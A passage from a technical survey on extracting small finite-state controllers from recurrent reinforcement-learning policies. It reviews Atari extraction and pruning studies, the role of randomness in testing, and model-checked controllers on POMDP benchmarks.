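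Koul and colleagues traced these losses, including the missed fire button in Breakout, to rare situations that the QBNs reconstructed poorly. QBN training minimises the average error over all recorded steps, so a situation that occurs once in a long game has almost no effect on training, even if the rest of the game depends on that situation. They suggest looking for training methods that give such situations more weight.

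Extracting a small machine that matches a weak network's score doesn't show that a small machine could play the game well. In Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a busy road, the extracted machine has one state because the network always moved up. That policy scored 21 points, compared with 30.3 for the deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known game-playing agent that Koul and colleagues list for comparison. In Space Invaders, their network scored 1,820, while another recurrent network trained with the same algorithm had reached 23,846.

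### Decision points and functional pruning

Danesh and colleagues, from the same research group, re-examined the method on seven deterministic games, leaving out Freeway and adding Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. They also used three control tasks with some randomness (Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander). They looked for decision points, the states whose next state depends on the observation, instead of minimising the machines.

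They first simplified each machine's diagram with what they call interpretable reductions, which leave the machine's behaviour unchanged. These reductions replace each sequence that has no decision points with a single arrow, merge parallel arrows between the same two states, unroll loops that the machine goes through only once per visit, and collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect.

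In one of the Pong machines, this left a single decision point, reached once per round, that led to one of three loops. To find out what the choice depended on, Danesh and colleagues compared images that led to different loops and estimated how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the images' codes. The most important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The images were almost identical, but the ball started from a slightly different position in odd and even rounds. The policy had no apparent reason to respond to this difference, so the result doesn't show that it was following the play.

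A policy can depend on an observation without gaining anything from it. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. To detect such cases, they developed functional pruning, which works as follows:

1. Take a decision point and remove its least-used branch.
2. Run the machine. Whenever it would have taken the removed branch, make it take the most-used branch instead.
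3. Make the removal permanent if the score does not fall by more than a set amount. Otherwise restore the branch.
4. Continue with the next branch, and then with the other decision points.

If no decision points remain, the machine is an open-loop policy, which plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever it observes. The table shows the results for the two QBN sizes used on each task.

| Task | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after pruning | Score before pruning | Score after pruning |
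|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5; 5 | 0; 0 | 60; 60 | 60; 60 |
| Boxing | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 100; 100 | 100; 100 |
| Breakout | 4; 5 | 0; 0 | 404; 404 | 404; 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43; 34 | 0; 0 | 3,060; 3,060 | 3,060; 3,080 |
| Pong | 0; 2 | 0; 0 | 21; 21 | 21; 21 |
| Seaquest | 46; 18 | 0; 0 | 2,580; 2,580 | 2,580; 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102; 35 | 0; 0 | 1,820; 1,820 | 1,820; 1,820 |
| Cart Pole | 6; 7 | 2; 2 | 500; 500 | 500; 500 |
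| Acrobot | 9; 79 | 2; 2 | −77.1; −77.1 | −80.7; −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 195; 249 | 184; 230 | 180.4; 204.9 | 172.2; 197.3 |

All seven Atari policies scored no lower when run without observations. Danesh and colleagues then repeated the analysis with networks trained by R2D2, a newer algorithm, and again no decision points remained in any game. Some of these networks played much better, scoring more than 50,000 in Space Invaders and 380,000 in Seaquest, so the result is not limited to weak policies.

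This result is less surprising than it looks because, in a deterministic game, replaying the actions recorded from any episode earns the same score. An equally good open-loop policy therefore always exists. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a network need not learn such a policy and might be expected to make meaningful use of its observations.

Pruning cannot show what the network learned, because the pruned machine is tested in the same deterministic game. If the game plays out the same way every time, a memory state can be a decision point only if the machine visits it more than once and moves to different states afterwards. The Boxing machines each had more than a thousand states and no decision points. A network that used its opponent's moves to choose its own could have produced the same machine, because the opponent made the same moves every time.

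Pruning shows that the machine can respond the same way each time it returns to a state, so in Pong, one repeated loop of actions wins the points in both odd and even rounds. This shows how little Pong requires of a player, but not how the network would respond to a different game.

The control tasks give better evidence about whether policies use their observations. In Cart Pole, which starts from random positions, the pruned machine has four states, two of which are decision points. It pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until a combination of velocity and angle triggers a switch back. In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, more than 90% of the decision points remained after pruning, so the policy depended on its observations. Full minimisation reduced the two Lunar Lander machines to 41 and 19 states, but their scores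 fell to 165 and 147.

These tasks are a weak test of memory because their observations already include velocities. Memory could be useful in Atari, since a single image does not show which way a ball is moving, but nothing in the games is random. In the two studies, only Tracker and the Tomita grammars required the agent to combine memory with unpredictable observations, and their correct machines have at most ten states.

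### Two readings of Pong

Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong policy was purely reactive, choosing each action from the current image alone. Danesh and colleagues found that theirs could be reduced to an open-loop policy, which ignores the image. These descriptions are opposites, but both can fit the same recorded game.

Suppose the paddle moves up at step 50 in every game. Since the game never varies, the image at step 50 is also the same every time, so "move up at step 50" and "move up when the screen looks like this" describe the recorded behaviour equally well. If each image occurs at only one point in the game, it is enough to determine what happens next, so a policy could appear to play perfect Pong from single images that don't show the ball's direction.

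If the ball appeared a few steps late, an open-loop policy would move too early, while a reactive one would wait for the right image. Resetting the network's hidden state would also distinguish the two, but neither study reports such a test.

The small size of the Pong machine is not evidence that the policy is reactive. A table whose observation symbols hardly ever repeat tends to shrink to about one state per action, whatever the network was doing (see the section on discretisation). Koul and colleagues' Pong tables had between 371 and 374 symbols for 373 to 383 states, so with three actions one would expect them to shrink to roughly the three or four states that they found.

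This explanation is an inference from the published totals, because the papers do not list the individual transitions that would show how many symbols occurred more than once. It fits later results from Danesh and colleagues, who also obtained three- and four-state Pong machines, both from their original network and from the one trained with R2D2. Tables with so many symbols would probably have produced similar sizes for almost any policy, so the similar sizes are weak evidence of replication.

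Boxing has the same problem. It has 18 actions, and the minimised machines in the two studies have between 13 and 19 states. Koul and colleagues concluded that their Boxing policy used both memory and observations, but Danesh and colleagues' machines had no decision points even before pruning.

In Breakout and Space Invaders, which have four actions each, the minimum number of states was usually between 6 and 12, so some symbols must have recurred in ways that kept states from merging. The size still depends on the discretisation, as Danesh and colleagues' Space Invaders machine had 30 states with the smaller QBNs and 11 with the larger ones.

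Anyone could check the Pong inference, because Koul and colleagues published their trained networks, and their program saves the tables before and after minimisation. They could count how often each symbol occurs, then fill in the blanks by querying the discretised network and minimise again. They could also use a program such as Saarland University's *MeMin*, which finds the smallest Mealy machine for a table with blanks, to test how much of the reduction depends on the freedom to fill them.

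The same doubt does not apply to Koul and colleagues' Bowling machine, because its table had a single column and almost no blanks. With only one observation symbol, the recurrent layer received the same input at every step, and the policy still scored 60 without fine-tuning, so the network's score did not depend on differences between the images. The extracted controller is therefore certainly open-loop. It plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop.

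The Bowling machine has two sizes, 24 and 33 states. A complete table with one column has a unique smallest machine, which depends only on the sequence of actions. If the tables were complete, the two machines must play different sequences that earn the same score, so at least one of them chooses different actions from the original network, although both match its score.

Danesh and colleagues used a different Bowling network, with eight filters in its last image-processing layer instead of four. The machines extracted from it distinguished between images, but pruning removed every decision point. In both cases an open-loop controller was enough for deterministic Bowling, although only the first network was shown not to need its images.

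*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects more broadly that researchers treat the minimised machine as equivalent to the agent, when the agent only acts as if it were following the machine and does not work that way internally. The Pong dispute also shows that when all the data come from one repeated game, two incompatible machines can describe the agent's actions equally well.

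### What a test with randomness would add

Memorising a sequence of actions can work very well in deterministic Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which stores every history it has tried and follows the best one, occasionally taking random actions to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

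To penalise memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions: at each time step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. They trained and scored the Brute and the DQN both with and without sticky actions:

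| Game | Brute: deterministic | Brute: sticky actions | DQN: deterministic | DQN: sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In deterministic Space Invaders, the Brute scored more than twice as high as the DQN, although the Brute had only found a good sequence of actions. A high score in a deterministic game is therefore no evidence that a policy, or a controller extracted from it, can respond to what happens in the game.

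Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, ran an experiment closer to the one that the extracted controllers need. They tested two similar agents under various kinds of randomness, the first trained in deterministic games and the second trained with occasional random actions. Replacing just 0.5% of actions with random ones drastically reduced the first agent's performance. Randomly repeating the previous action harmed the first agent just as much but had very little effect on the second. Starting the game after a random delay was a less useful test because it also hurt the second agent considerably. Machado and colleagues add that the game remains deterministic after such a delay, so methods like the Brute can still do well.

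Randomness would help extraction in two ways. First, more combinations of memory state and observation symbol would occur, which would fill many of the blanks in the transition table and leave minimisation less freedom to merge states. Second, one could run the network and the controller on episodes that differ from the recorded ones. If only the controller's score fell, the extraction would have lost something important. If both scores fell sharply, the network itself had probably memorised its games. A small controller that scored about as well as a successful network under these conditions would be much stronger evidence than the published scores. Danesh and colleagues tried some stochastic Atari games, but the resulting machines were hard to analyse.

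Sticky actions cannot detect every open-loop policy. As Hausknecht and Stone note, repeating actions does not affect a policy that always takes the same action, and the Freeway network is an example. Such cases can be tested directly by replacing every image with the same one and checking whether any action changes.

A good score in a random environment also would not show what the policy responds to. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can tell the ball's height from the paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that agents rely on this shortcut, even though maps of the pixels that influence their actions highlight the ball as well as both paddles. To expose the shortcut, they made the opponent stand still while the ball approaches the agent. This should make the game no harder,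 but agents that rely on the shortcut do worse. They trained their agents with sticky actions, so randomness alone did not prevent such shortcuts across the games they studied. Their agents were not recurrent, but a symbol in an extracted Pong machine could just as easily stand for the position of the opponent's paddle as for that of the ball.

### Later use of the method

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Atari extraction experiments. The closest work is Danesh and colleagues' analysis of the R2D2 networks, which used the same method and deterministic games.

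Other researchers have applied the method to new problems. *Program Machine Policy* (2023), for example, uses it on a policy that switches between short, readable programs. The current program already serves as a discrete memory, so only the observations need a QBN. A shorter code for the observations gives a simpler machine but can reduce performance more.

In 2026, Hudák and colleagues cited Koul and colleagues as support for the idea that recurrent policies often have a smaller finite-state representation. The tests with known machines support this idea for tasks with small discrete solutions. The Atari results add little support for it in policies that must remember and react, because a fixed sequence of actions would have done just as well in those games. Hudák and colleagues' own experiments are more informative about such policies because they compute each controller's value in a model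 that includes the environment's randomness.

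## Testing an extracted controller against a model of the environment

With a model of the environment, one can calculate a controller's value over every episode that could occur, including those missing from the recorded data. The deterministic Atari games could not provide such a test. Researchers have tested extracted controllers this way on problems with up to four million states. In the best cases, controllers with three nodes came within 5% of the value of the networks they imitated. It is less clear how much of that value depends on memory, because the studies lack some simple control experiments.

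### The induced Markov chain

When a finite controller runs in a known POMDP, the current world state s and memory node n together determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. Suppose that the agent observes z in state s. Let α(a | n, z) be the probability that the controller takes action a, and μ(n′ | n, z) the probability that it moves to node n′. The probability of going from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) is then

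P(s′, n′ | s, n) = μ(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ α(a | n, z) · T(s, a, s′).

These probabilities define the induced Markov chain, which has no choices left in it. (If the memory update also depends on the action, as in the controllers of Carr and colleagues, μ moves inside the sum.) The value of each pair is its expected immediate reward plus the average value of the pairs that can follow it:

V(s, n) = Σₐ α(a | n, z) · R(s, a) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′),

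where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, n′). The controller's value is V at the initial state and initial node, or an average if the initial state is random.

If the aim is to reach a goal, V is the probability of success. It equals 1 at the goal, and the equations for all other states have no reward term. Each state usually has only a few possible successors, so most transition probabilities are zero. This allows model-checking programs such as PRISM and Storm to solve systems with millions of these equations, to within a small numerical error.

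Some specifications concern the order of events, such as "visit A, then B, and never hit an obstacle". To check these, a model checker adds to each pair the state of a finite automaton, which is built from the specification and records how much of the task the agent has completed. The chain becomes larger but remains finite because the automaton is finite.

### A five-state example

Carr and colleagues illustrate the test with a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent starts in state s₀, s₁ or s₂, each with probability 1/3, and cannot tell these states apart. It should reach s₃ with probability at least 0.9, and s₄ is a dead end. The following transitions reproduce the probabilities that they report:

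| State | After "up" | After "down" |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | s₁ | s₄ |
| s₁ | s₁ | s₃ |
| s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |

A one-node controller that always goes up gives the equations V(s₂) = 1, V(s₀) = V(s₁) and V(s₁) = V(s₁). The last equation holds for any number, so the equations do not determine V(s₀) or V(s₁). A model checker first finds the states from which the controller can never reach the goal and sets their values to 0. Here, those states are s₀ and s₁, so the agent's probability of success, averaged over the three equally likely starting states, is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3.

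Now take a controller with two nodes, U and D. It goes up in U, goes down in D, and switches node after every action. Starting in U, it can reach four pairs before the episode ends:

- V(s₁, D) = 1, because going down from s₁ leads to the goal.
- V(s₀, U) = V(s₁, D) = 1.
- V(s₁, U) = V(s₁, D) = 1.
- V(s₂, U) = 1, because going up from s₂ leads to the goal.

The agent therefore always succeeds, wherever it starts.

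A single node can also meet the requirement in this example if it randomises, although the example is meant to show why memory helps. Suppose the node goes up with probability p < 1. From s₁ the agent eventually goes down and reaches the goal, so V(s₁) = 1. From s₀ and s₂ it succeeds only if its first move is up, so V(s₀) = V(s₂) = p. The average is (1 + 2p)/3, which is 0.93 for p = 0.9. Memory is necessary only if the agent must succeed with certainty or quickly. At p = 0.9, the memoryless agent spends ten steps in s₁ on average.

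### What the guarantee covers

As Carr and colleagues state explicitly, the calculated value is guaranteed for the controller but not for the network it came from. A network could alternate between up and down like the two-node controller after most histories but act differently after the rest, and the chain would not show the difference.

If the network stays in use, one can combine the calculation with the disagreement test based on Foster and colleagues' bound. For example, if a deterministic controller has a verified success probability of 0.85 and a deterministic network agrees with it throughout 1,000 fresh episodes, the network's success probability is at least about 0.847, with 95% confidence. This figure is statistical, so it is not exact like the model checker's result.

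The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the transition function gives too low a probability of wheel slip, the calculated value can be wrong for the real robot even though the calculation is correct.

### Checking, retraining and adding nodes

Carr, Jansen and Topcu developed a procedure that uses the result of each check to improve the policy. In the 2021 version, it works as follows:

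1. Calculate the best policy for an easier version of the problem, in which the agent can see the state. Record what this policy does, keeping the observations and actions but not the states.
2. Train an LSTM to predict the recorded actions from the observations.
3. Extract a controller from the LSTM with a quantised bottleneck network.
4. Build the induced Markov chain and check it against the specification.
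5. If the controller fails, find the critical pairs of state and node, from which it is too unlikely to satisfy the specification. These form a counterexample.
6. Depending on how random the controller's actions are at the critical pairs, either retrain the network on new data or allow the controller more memory, and repeat.

The measure of randomness in the last step is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ q(a) · log q(a), where q(a) is the probability of action a. The base of the logarithm is the number of actions, so the entropy is 0 when the controller always takes the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. If the average over the critical pairs exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the procedure collects more data, on the theory that the network is guessing in situations it has rarely seen. If the average is lower, the network has learned definite choices, and the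 controller may need more nodes to reproduce them. (The outline of the 2020 paper gives this rule the other way round, but Carr and colleagues use the same version as in 2021 when they define it in detail.)

In the five-state example, the controller that always goes up has an entropy of 0, so the procedure correctly adds a node. However, high entropy can have causes other than a lack of data. A policy that can observe the state moves up from s₀ and s₂ and down from s₁, so two thirds of the recorded first moves are up. A network that fits these records perfectly moves up with probability 2/3 at the first step, and then down if it has not reached the goal. It succeeds with probability 2/3 from s₀, 1 from s₁ and 2/3 from s₂, or 0.78 overall. The entropy of its first move is 0.92, but more records of the same kind would not change it.

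Carr and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting the new sequences from critical states and changing the policy that generates them. For each observation, they choose the action probabilities that give the best worst-case result across the states that produce that observation. The number of critical states fell as retraining continued, and the policies generally stopped improving much after about eight rounds.

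Imitating a policy that sees the state has another cost, which is clearest in RockSample. In this problem, a rover has to decide which rocks are worth drilling, and it can check a rock with an unreliable sensor. A policy that already knows which rocks are good never checks any, so the network has no examples of checking to learn from. Carr and colleagues had to force random checks into the data, and the extracted controllers still earned less than those of a conventional POMDP solver:

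| Problem | Extracted controller | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks | 16.11 | 18.04 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, 5 rocks | 15.00 | 19.23 |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 19.53 | 21.46 |

The results were better on Navigation, where an agent has to reach a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles and sees only its immediate surroundings. On a 4 × 4 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a solver based on PRISM. That solver ran out of memory on larger grids. For the 20 × 20 and 30 × 30 grids, Carr and colleagues trained the network on data from a 10 × 10 grid, which is possible because the observations are the same. Model checking showed that the extracted controllers succeeded with probability 0.98 on the 20 × 20 grid and 0.97 on the 30 × 30 grid, which has about four million states.

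On a 5 × 5 grid, checking took 2 of the procedure's 312 seconds, while training took two thirds of the time. On a 40 × 40 grid, building and checking the chain took so long that the procedure exceeded its limit of 100,000 seconds.

Carr and colleagues describe their automatically extracted policies as within 2% of the optimum, but this is true of only some problems. RockSample is one exception. Another is a task on a slippery 4 × 4 grid, where the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.80, compared with 0.90 for the PRISM-based solver. Training on data from a policy that kept track of progress through the task raised the controller's probability of success to 0.85.

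These experiments also don't show how much value was lost in extracting the controller. Carr and colleagues report how well the network predicted its training data (between 84% and 90% on Navigation) and how well the controller performed, but not how well the network performed in the POMDP. If a controller performed poorly, the cause could therefore be the network rather than the extraction.

### Value against memory size

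The same line of work provides the best evidence on how value changes with the number of nodes. In an earlier version, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the memory updates by hand, using rules such as "change node when an observation repeats". The network only had to learn which action to take for each observation and node. They compared these controllers with memoryless ones on Navigation:

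| Grid | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Most of the benefit came from the second node. On the 5 × 5 grid, this kind of memory helped little, although the automatically extracted controller later reached 0.95. On the 10 × 10 grid, eight nodes did worse than four. A controller with eight nodes can ignore four of them, so this drop must come from the training or the handwritten rules. On the 20 × 20 grid, a memoryless controller already succeeded with probability 0.96, and the extracted controller with memory raised this only to 0.98, though that still halved the failure rate.

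What the nodes record can matter more than how many there are. On a maze with ten extra rows, a handwritten memory with 11 nodes led to an average cost of 100, while the five-node controller that Carr and colleagues extracted had an average cost of 23. On a 25 × 25 grid with no landmarks except the goal, the handwritten memory had 24 nodes and a cost of 531, while the extracted controller had 16 nodes and a cost of 35.

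In 2021, Carr and colleagues plotted the value of automatically extracted controllers against the maximum memory size. Value rose at first and usually levelled off at a size between 6 and 8, but at about 2 for the 4 × 4 Navigation grid. In the largest RockSample problem, the one-node controller drove straight to the exit without drilling any rocks and earned a reward of 10, about half of what larger controllers earned.

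These sizes could be counts of bottleneck units or memory nodes, because the paper uses the same symbol for both. Six to eight three-valued units would allow between 729 and 6,561 nodes, so a curve that levels off there would be little evidence about small controllers. The axis label and the description of the smallest RockSample controller suggest that the sizes are node counts. The 2020 paper also lists controllers with 2 to 16 nodes for similar problems, which is consistent with this reading.

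Each point on the curves is also the best of ten rounds of retraining. The guarantee for the chosen controller still holds, because its value is calculated rather than estimated. But the points may come from different networks, so the curves combine the effect of more memory with that of better training. They show how good a controller of each size the whole procedure can produce, not how many nodes a given network needs.

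### Seven larger problems

Hudák and colleagues directly compared the network with the controller, which the earlier work had not done. They trained LSTM policies by reinforcement learning on seven problems with between 4,800 and 520,000 states, using ten random seeds for each. From each network they extracted one controller with Alergia and another with their Gumbel-softmax surrogate, then calculated both controllers' values with Storm.

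They also ran SAYNT, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which combines PAYNT and Storm to search for controllers directly. SAYNT had 30 minutes per problem, about as long as training and extraction took together. In the table, higher values are better. The last three rows are success probabilities, and the negative values are costs. Each value is the mean of the middle half of the ten runs, except for SAYNT, which always gives the same result.

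| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (average nodes) | Surrogate (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
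| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The surrogate's controllers came within 5% of the network's value on every problem. Alergia's controllers lost up to 10%, although they had more nodes. This is good evidence that extracted controllers have nearly the same value as the network, and unlike the Atari scores, it comes from environments with real randomness.

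On the five largest problems, both kinds of controller beat SAYNT. Hudák and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00098 for each comparison. This is the probability that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, and it means the extracted controller was better with all ten seeds. On the maze, the typical network beat SAYNT but the typical controllers did not, so a 4% loss in extraction was enough to remove the advantage.

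Rocks-16 is the clear exception. SAYNT's controller had a cost of 36.91, while the networks' typical cost was 48.17, 31% higher. The three-node controllers added only another 1%, so nearly all of the gap comes from training rather than extraction. A small controller can therefore perform almost as well as its network and still be far from the best available policy. Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to SAYNT's full knowledge of the model, which helps most on small problems. Rocks-16 appears to be related to RockSample, where Carr and colleagues also did poorly, although their networks learned by imitation and these learned by trial and error.

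Hudák and colleagues estimated the networks' values by simulation but calculated the controllers' values with a model checker. For each network, they ran 512 simulations in parallel for 600 steps, which usually gave more than 2,000 episodes. When the success probability is near 0.6, the estimate for a single network has a margin of error of about two percentage points. They counted unfinished episodes as failures, whereas the model checker has no time limit, so the comparison could favour the controllers. The effect is probably small, because simulated values for the controllers were close to the calculated ones.

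In these problems, some actions are illegal in some states. During training, the simulator replaced an illegal choice with a random legal one. When recording data for extraction, Hudák and colleagues instead removed illegal actions from the network's options, which slightly changed its performance. The extracted controllers therefore imitate a slightly different policy from the one that was trained.

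### Did the controllers need their memory?

Hudák and colleagues capped the surrogate at three nodes. For these seven problems, they report no one-node controllers and no surrogate controllers with two, five or ten nodes. One node might therefore have done as well on some of them, especially since the surrogate's design favours reacting to the current observation.

The size of 3.0 in their results does not settle the question. For their experiments on families of environments, they say they count only the nodes a controller can reach, but they do not say this about the single problems, where the reported size may simply be the number of nodes they set. Even a node the controller visits often may be redundant, if the controller behaves the same way in it as in another node.

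Results from SAYNT give some indirect evidence that memory helps. SAYNT starts with one-node controllers, which are memoryless, and normally allows more nodes only after it has searched all of those or has found a better policy by exploring beliefs. On evade-n17, which has seven actions and about 158,000 observations, there could be as many as 7 to the power of 158,000 one-node controllers. Hudák and colleagues note that on large problems SAYNT relies mainly on a memoryless policy that it finds early and cannot improve. The three-node controllers do much better than these policies, with 0.84 against 0.58 on evade-n17, for example. But a memoryless policy found early may be far from the best one, especially since SAYNT's search does not consider randomised actions.

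The same uncertainty affects the one problem that has a memoryless result from another source. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran PAYNT on network-3-8-20 and got a controller with a cost of 11.04. It has about 4,400 entries, two for each of the 2,205 observations, so it has one node. SAYNT reached a cost of 10 in their tests, slightly better than the 10.45 in the later comparison. The three-node controllers beat all of these, with a cost of 7.70. The proven lower bound is 4.31, so the optimum could be lower still.

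If 11.04 were the best possible memoryless cost, memory would account for the whole 3.68-point improvement to the network's 7.36, and the three-node controller would keep 3.34 points of it, or 91%. If the best memoryless cost were instead 7.80, memory would account for only 0.44 points, and the controller would keep 0.10 of them, or 23%. The published values are compatible with both cases, and only an experiment with memoryless policies can distinguish them.

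### Controls for a sound test

Model checking removes the uncertainty about a controller's value, but interpreting that value requires other experimental controls. The table shows which of these controls the two groups used on single environments.

| Control | Carr and colleagues | Hudák and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless baseline | on some problems | only indirectly, through SAYNT |
| Sweep over sizes | yes, with retraining | no |
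| Same surrogate with continuous memory | no | no |
| Network's value on fresh random episodes | not reported | yes |
| Several seeds | no | ten |
| Fidelity beside value | no | no |

The memoryless baseline matters most. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state perform better than agents with less, other things being equal. A memoryless agent's performance is the floor, and the performance of an agent given a complete record of its observations can serve as the ceiling. In the game Battleship, for instance, a memoryless agent sees only whether its last shot hit, while an agent with perfect memory sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses. An agent that could see the ships would do better still, but memory alone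 can't match that. If the floor and ceiling are close together, a one-node controller will do well, and its success doesn't show whether a network's memory can be compressed.

Recurrent and memoryless agents often differ in more than memory. Tao and colleagues found that network width and the number of simulations run in parallel can change the results considerably. In some robot control tasks with hidden velocities, recurrent agents even outperformed memoryless agents that could see the full state. Those memoryless agents already had the hidden information, so the recurrent agents' advantage must have come from some other difference in how the networks learn. A memoryless baseline should therefore use the same training method and a network of similar size.

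The memoryless policy used for comparison should also maximise reward and be free to randomise. A one-node copy of a policy that uses memory can be much worse than the best memoryless policy. In the five-state example, the three sequences that a policy with full information produces contain four decisions, two up and two down. The one-node controller that best fits these decisions goes up half the time and succeeds with probability 2/3, while one that goes up 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.93. Comparing a two-node controller only with the fitted one-node controller would exaggerate the value of memory.

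Extracting controllers of different sizes would show where the value stops rising. All sizes should be extracted from the same set of trained networks, so that only the number of nodes changes. Simulation noise cannot cause differences between sizes, because the model checker calculates each value. However, the drop from four to eight nodes on the 10 × 10 Navigation grid suggests that the extraction itself can cause them, so it should be repeated several times at each size.

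A surrogate with continuous memory, which lacks the discrete layer, helps explain why a controller might perform worse than its network. If this surrogate matches the network and the discrete one does not, the cause is the limit on memory. If both fall short by the same amount, the imitation has failed, perhaps because the recorded episodes lack important situations, and adding nodes will not help. Hudák and colleagues ran this comparison on one family of environments but not on the seven single problems.

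The random seed affects extraction as well as training. On maze-10, the middle half of the ten networks had values within 0.03 of each other, but the middle half of the surrogate's controllers spanned 0.47. From a single run, one could have concluded either that extraction beats SAYNT on this problem or that it clearly loses. Carr and colleagues reported only the first result for each problem, and they acknowledge that repeated extractions might have given better ones. Extracting several controllers from each network would show how much of the variation comes from training and how much from extraction.

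Fresh random episodes are needed to estimate anything the model checker cannot calculate, including the network's value and its agreement with the controller. The episodes used for extraction are unsuitable for measuring agreement because the controller was fitted to them. The bounds of Ross and colleagues suggest measuring agreement both when the network chooses the actions and when the controller does.

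Neither group reports such a measure of agreement. On evade-n17, both kinds of controller match the network's success probability to within 0.01, but they could do so while choosing differently from the network in many situations. The match is therefore weak evidence of what the network remembers.

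## When the controller needs many memory states

Some recurrent policies have no small finite-state equivalent because their task requires the agent to keep many situations apart. But a controller can also turn out large, or a small one can perform badly, for other reasons. The policy may keep distinctions that do not affect its value, the extraction method may split one memory state into many, or the recorded data may miss rare situations. These causes call for different remedies, and tests can help tell them apart:

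| Cause | What tests would show |
|---|---|
| The task needs many distinctions | Value keeps rising as the number of nodes grows, whichever network or extraction method one uses. |
| The policy keeps irrelevant distinctions | Agreement with the network keeps rising with the number of nodes, but value levels off early. |
| The extraction method splits states | Merging nodes that behave identically shrinks the controller without changing its behaviour. |
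| The data miss rare situations | Extra nodes do not help, and a copy of the network with continuous memory also falls short. More data help both. |

### Ten signs and ten junctions

Suppose an agent passes ten numbered signs, each pointing left or right with equal probability, and then reaches ten numbered junctions. At each junction it must turn the way the sign with the same number pointed, and a single wrong turn ends the episode in failure. The signs can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Any two patterns require different turns at some junction, so a perfect controller needs at least 1,024 nodes. That many are also enough, because each node can represent one complete pattern.

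A recurrent network can store the same information in ten hidden units, one per sign. In general, k independent bits take k hidden units in a network but 2ᵏ nodes in a controller, so each additional sign adds one hidden unit but doubles the number of controller nodes.

If a smaller controller has M nodes and does not randomise, the node it is in after the last sign determines a fixed sequence of turns, which is right for only one pattern. The probability of success is therefore at most M/1,024, which is 50% for 512 nodes and about 3% for 32. Randomising does not raise this limit.

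The number of memory states a controller needs depends on how many facts the agent has to remember at once. If each junction came directly after its sign, two nodes would be enough. RockSample, where a rover looks for rocks worth drilling, is similar. The largest version that Carr and colleagues tested has eight rocks. The rover has to distinguish 3⁸ = 6,561 cases if it remembers whether each rock is good, bad or unchecked, but far fewer if it deals with each rock before checking the next. The Markov chain for their extracted controller had about 152,000 states, only 12 for each state of the problem, and the controller still earned 91% of a conventional solver's reward.

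### When the task is not the cause

Removing distinctions between memory states and measuring the controller's value again shows whether those distinctions matter. Danesh and colleagues test this with functional pruning, which removes branches from a machine as long as its score stays within a set tolerance. In Acrobot, pruning reduced a machine from 42 states to four with little loss of score, so most of the original distinctions had little effect on the reward.

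When the extraction method splits one state into several, the duplicates are easier to deal with, because merging them doesn't change the controller's behaviour. In one Tomita grammar experiment, for instance, merging reduced 316 discrete codes to the correct four states. Merging is a reliable test for duplicates only if the transition table is complete.

Missing data can look like a lack of memory, because in both cases the controller chooses badly at certain points. If the problem is missing data, adding nodes can make the controller's decisions worse. Carr and colleagues compared controllers with three memory limits as the amount of training data grew. With little data, the controllers with more memory tended to make more arbitrary decisions, as measured by the entropy of their action probabilities, but with a lot of data they made fewer. This may be because each extra node divides the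 same data into smaller portions, leaving fewer examples of what to do at each node.

### One policy for thousands of environments

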